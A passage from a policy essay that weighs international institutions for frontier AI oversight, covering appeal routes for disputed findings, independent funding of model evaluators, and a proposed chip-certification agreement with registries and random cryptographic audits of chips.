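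Holding the company to its promise not to sue seems fair to ICANN, but an AI body should make developers or complainants give up the right to go to court only if its own panel can hear all the evidence and order a remedy.

Thomas's plan has more steps for resolving disputes. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle with the body's staff, then go to a formal hearing, and could appeal to the board, the government supervisor and finally a federal court. This would improve on recent practice. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. Informal negotiations later ended the restrictions, but left no ruling for the next developer to rely on or for critics to challenge.

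The ladder ends in an American court, however, which may not satisfy the European Union or China. Companies cannot bring cases to the International Court of Justice, so governments would have to create a tribunal by treaty and trust its judges with secret test results. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the American security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological tests would require. Foreign judges would presumably face the same barrier.

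An AI tribunal would also have to act quickly. The ILO's 14-year wait for a ruling on strikes was tolerable because the convention's text stayed the same. A judgment on a frontier model would be useless if it took even two or three years, so the tribunal would need the power to suspend a release while it considered the case.

### Who writes the tests, and who pays?

Codex can start its debates from an expert panel's finding because toxicology has established ways to estimate a safe residue level. Frontier AI has no evaluation methods as mature. Models soon score near the maximum on a benchmark, which then stops distinguishing between them, and developers often report results without saying how uncertain they are. A model may also change after it passes a test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying how a company tests and monitors its models rather than a score from a single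 day.

AI also differs in who controls access. A laboratory can buy ractopamine and test it without the manufacturer's permission, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it or a law requires it. Without a right of access, even an independent scientific panel would see only what the companies chose to show it.

The CFR proposal divides the work into three parts with separate funding. One group would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", with no funding from AI companies. The industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The proposal suggests combining the national-security expertise of RAND, a research organisation, with the civil-rights expertise of groups such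 as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Industry should be kept out of writing the specifications because a favorable definition can help a company more than a lenient inspector can, as the definition of conflict diamonds helped traders in stones from Marange. If a specification for cybersecurity tests did not cover models that a developer uses only in-house, even the most rigorous evaluators would not test them. Nguyen and colleagues also compare company-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from issuers of securities and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

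But they do not say where the neutral money would come from. Congress could provide it, though Thomas considers its annual funding unstable. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, argues instead that fees from member companies can pay for evaluators and equipment without waiting for Congress, while the government keeps the final say over binding rules. Charitable foundations are an alternative, but a foundation with AI shares in its endowment would be hard to call neutral.

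Thomas's levy would not pass a strict reading of the CFR test either, because some suppliers of computing power, such as Google, also develop frontier models. Still, a tax that the law fixes in advance is much less dangerous than a voluntary contribution, because a company cannot reduce the tax when it dislikes a specification. The important point is who controls the payment, so a rule against all money that comes from AI companies may be stricter than independence requires.

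Staffing matters too. Thomas proposes that companies second engineers to the committees that draft rules, while full-time staff work only for the regulator. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, with conflict-of-interest rules to keep evaluation from becoming a route to a job at a developer. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason to judge it leniently. Strict rules on later employment would reduce that temptation but make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

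### Withholding chips

Advanced AI chips are the closest thing the industry has to ICANN's root. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, and many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield notes that even nuclear technology is less concentrated, with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier developers, and countries without a certificate could not import state-of-the-art chips. The scheme would begin with a unique identity for each chip and a registry, then add records of who holds the chips, random audits, and eventually security features on the chips themselves. Governments could apply the same principle at home by preventing companies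 that break the rules from building up a large stock of chips.

An auditor could check for secret training by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work, which protects the company's secrets.

If a developer in a certified country secretly trained a dangerous model and the government did nothing, the agency could withdraw the country's certificate and stop its chip imports. That would hurt every other company there that needed new chips, including those that had obeyed the rules, much as a country's honest diamond exporters suffer if it loses its place in the Kimberley Process. These companies would then have a strong reason to demand action from their government.

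A chip embargo faces serious objections. It works slowly, because the developer keeps the chips it already has, whereas a registry that loses its entry in the DNS root is out of business almost at once. The few companies that make the chips would also have to turn away some of their best customers, and Nvidia's chief executive has already opposed a regulator.

The threat may also weaken with time. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years. Many organisations that no chip regime would detect could afford that. Belfield accepts that the proposal would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

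People can already get around the controls by using models that anyone can download. In a comment on McElroy's article, Mark Datysgeld argued that AI has no equivalent of the single root, because people can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and adapt them. Many existing models run on an ordinary graphics card. Datysgeld thinks chip restrictions mostly determine who can operate at scale through official channels. This is a good objection to a scheme that claims to control all AI, but it is weaker against one that covers only the next and most capable models, because those have to be trained before anyone can download them.

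China is likely to object on political grounds. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's (2025) report for the China-based World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, describes export controls and "technological blockades" as a zero-sum approach that has not stopped the spread of AI and makes cooperation harder. It favours a system centred on the UN. If the United States and its allies controlled the certificates as well as the chips, Beijing would probably see the agreement as a continuation of the existing export controls. An agency that China helped run might overcome that suspicion, but Washington would then have to let an agency it did not control approve chip exports to its main rival.

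Other things a developer needs could serve instead. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This access might attract countries without a frontier developer, but would do little to restrain a company that already has its own models.

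Thomas would keep unapproved models from customers in the United States. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model there only if the regulator had certified it, and businesses could use a downloadable model only if it was on an approved register. A determined individual could easily get round these rules, but business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk, and a company with lawyers is unlikely to build its products on a banned model. In the long run, Google favours reciprocity, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals. That would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market but, like the Kimberley Process, it would rely on governments to be honest about their own industries.
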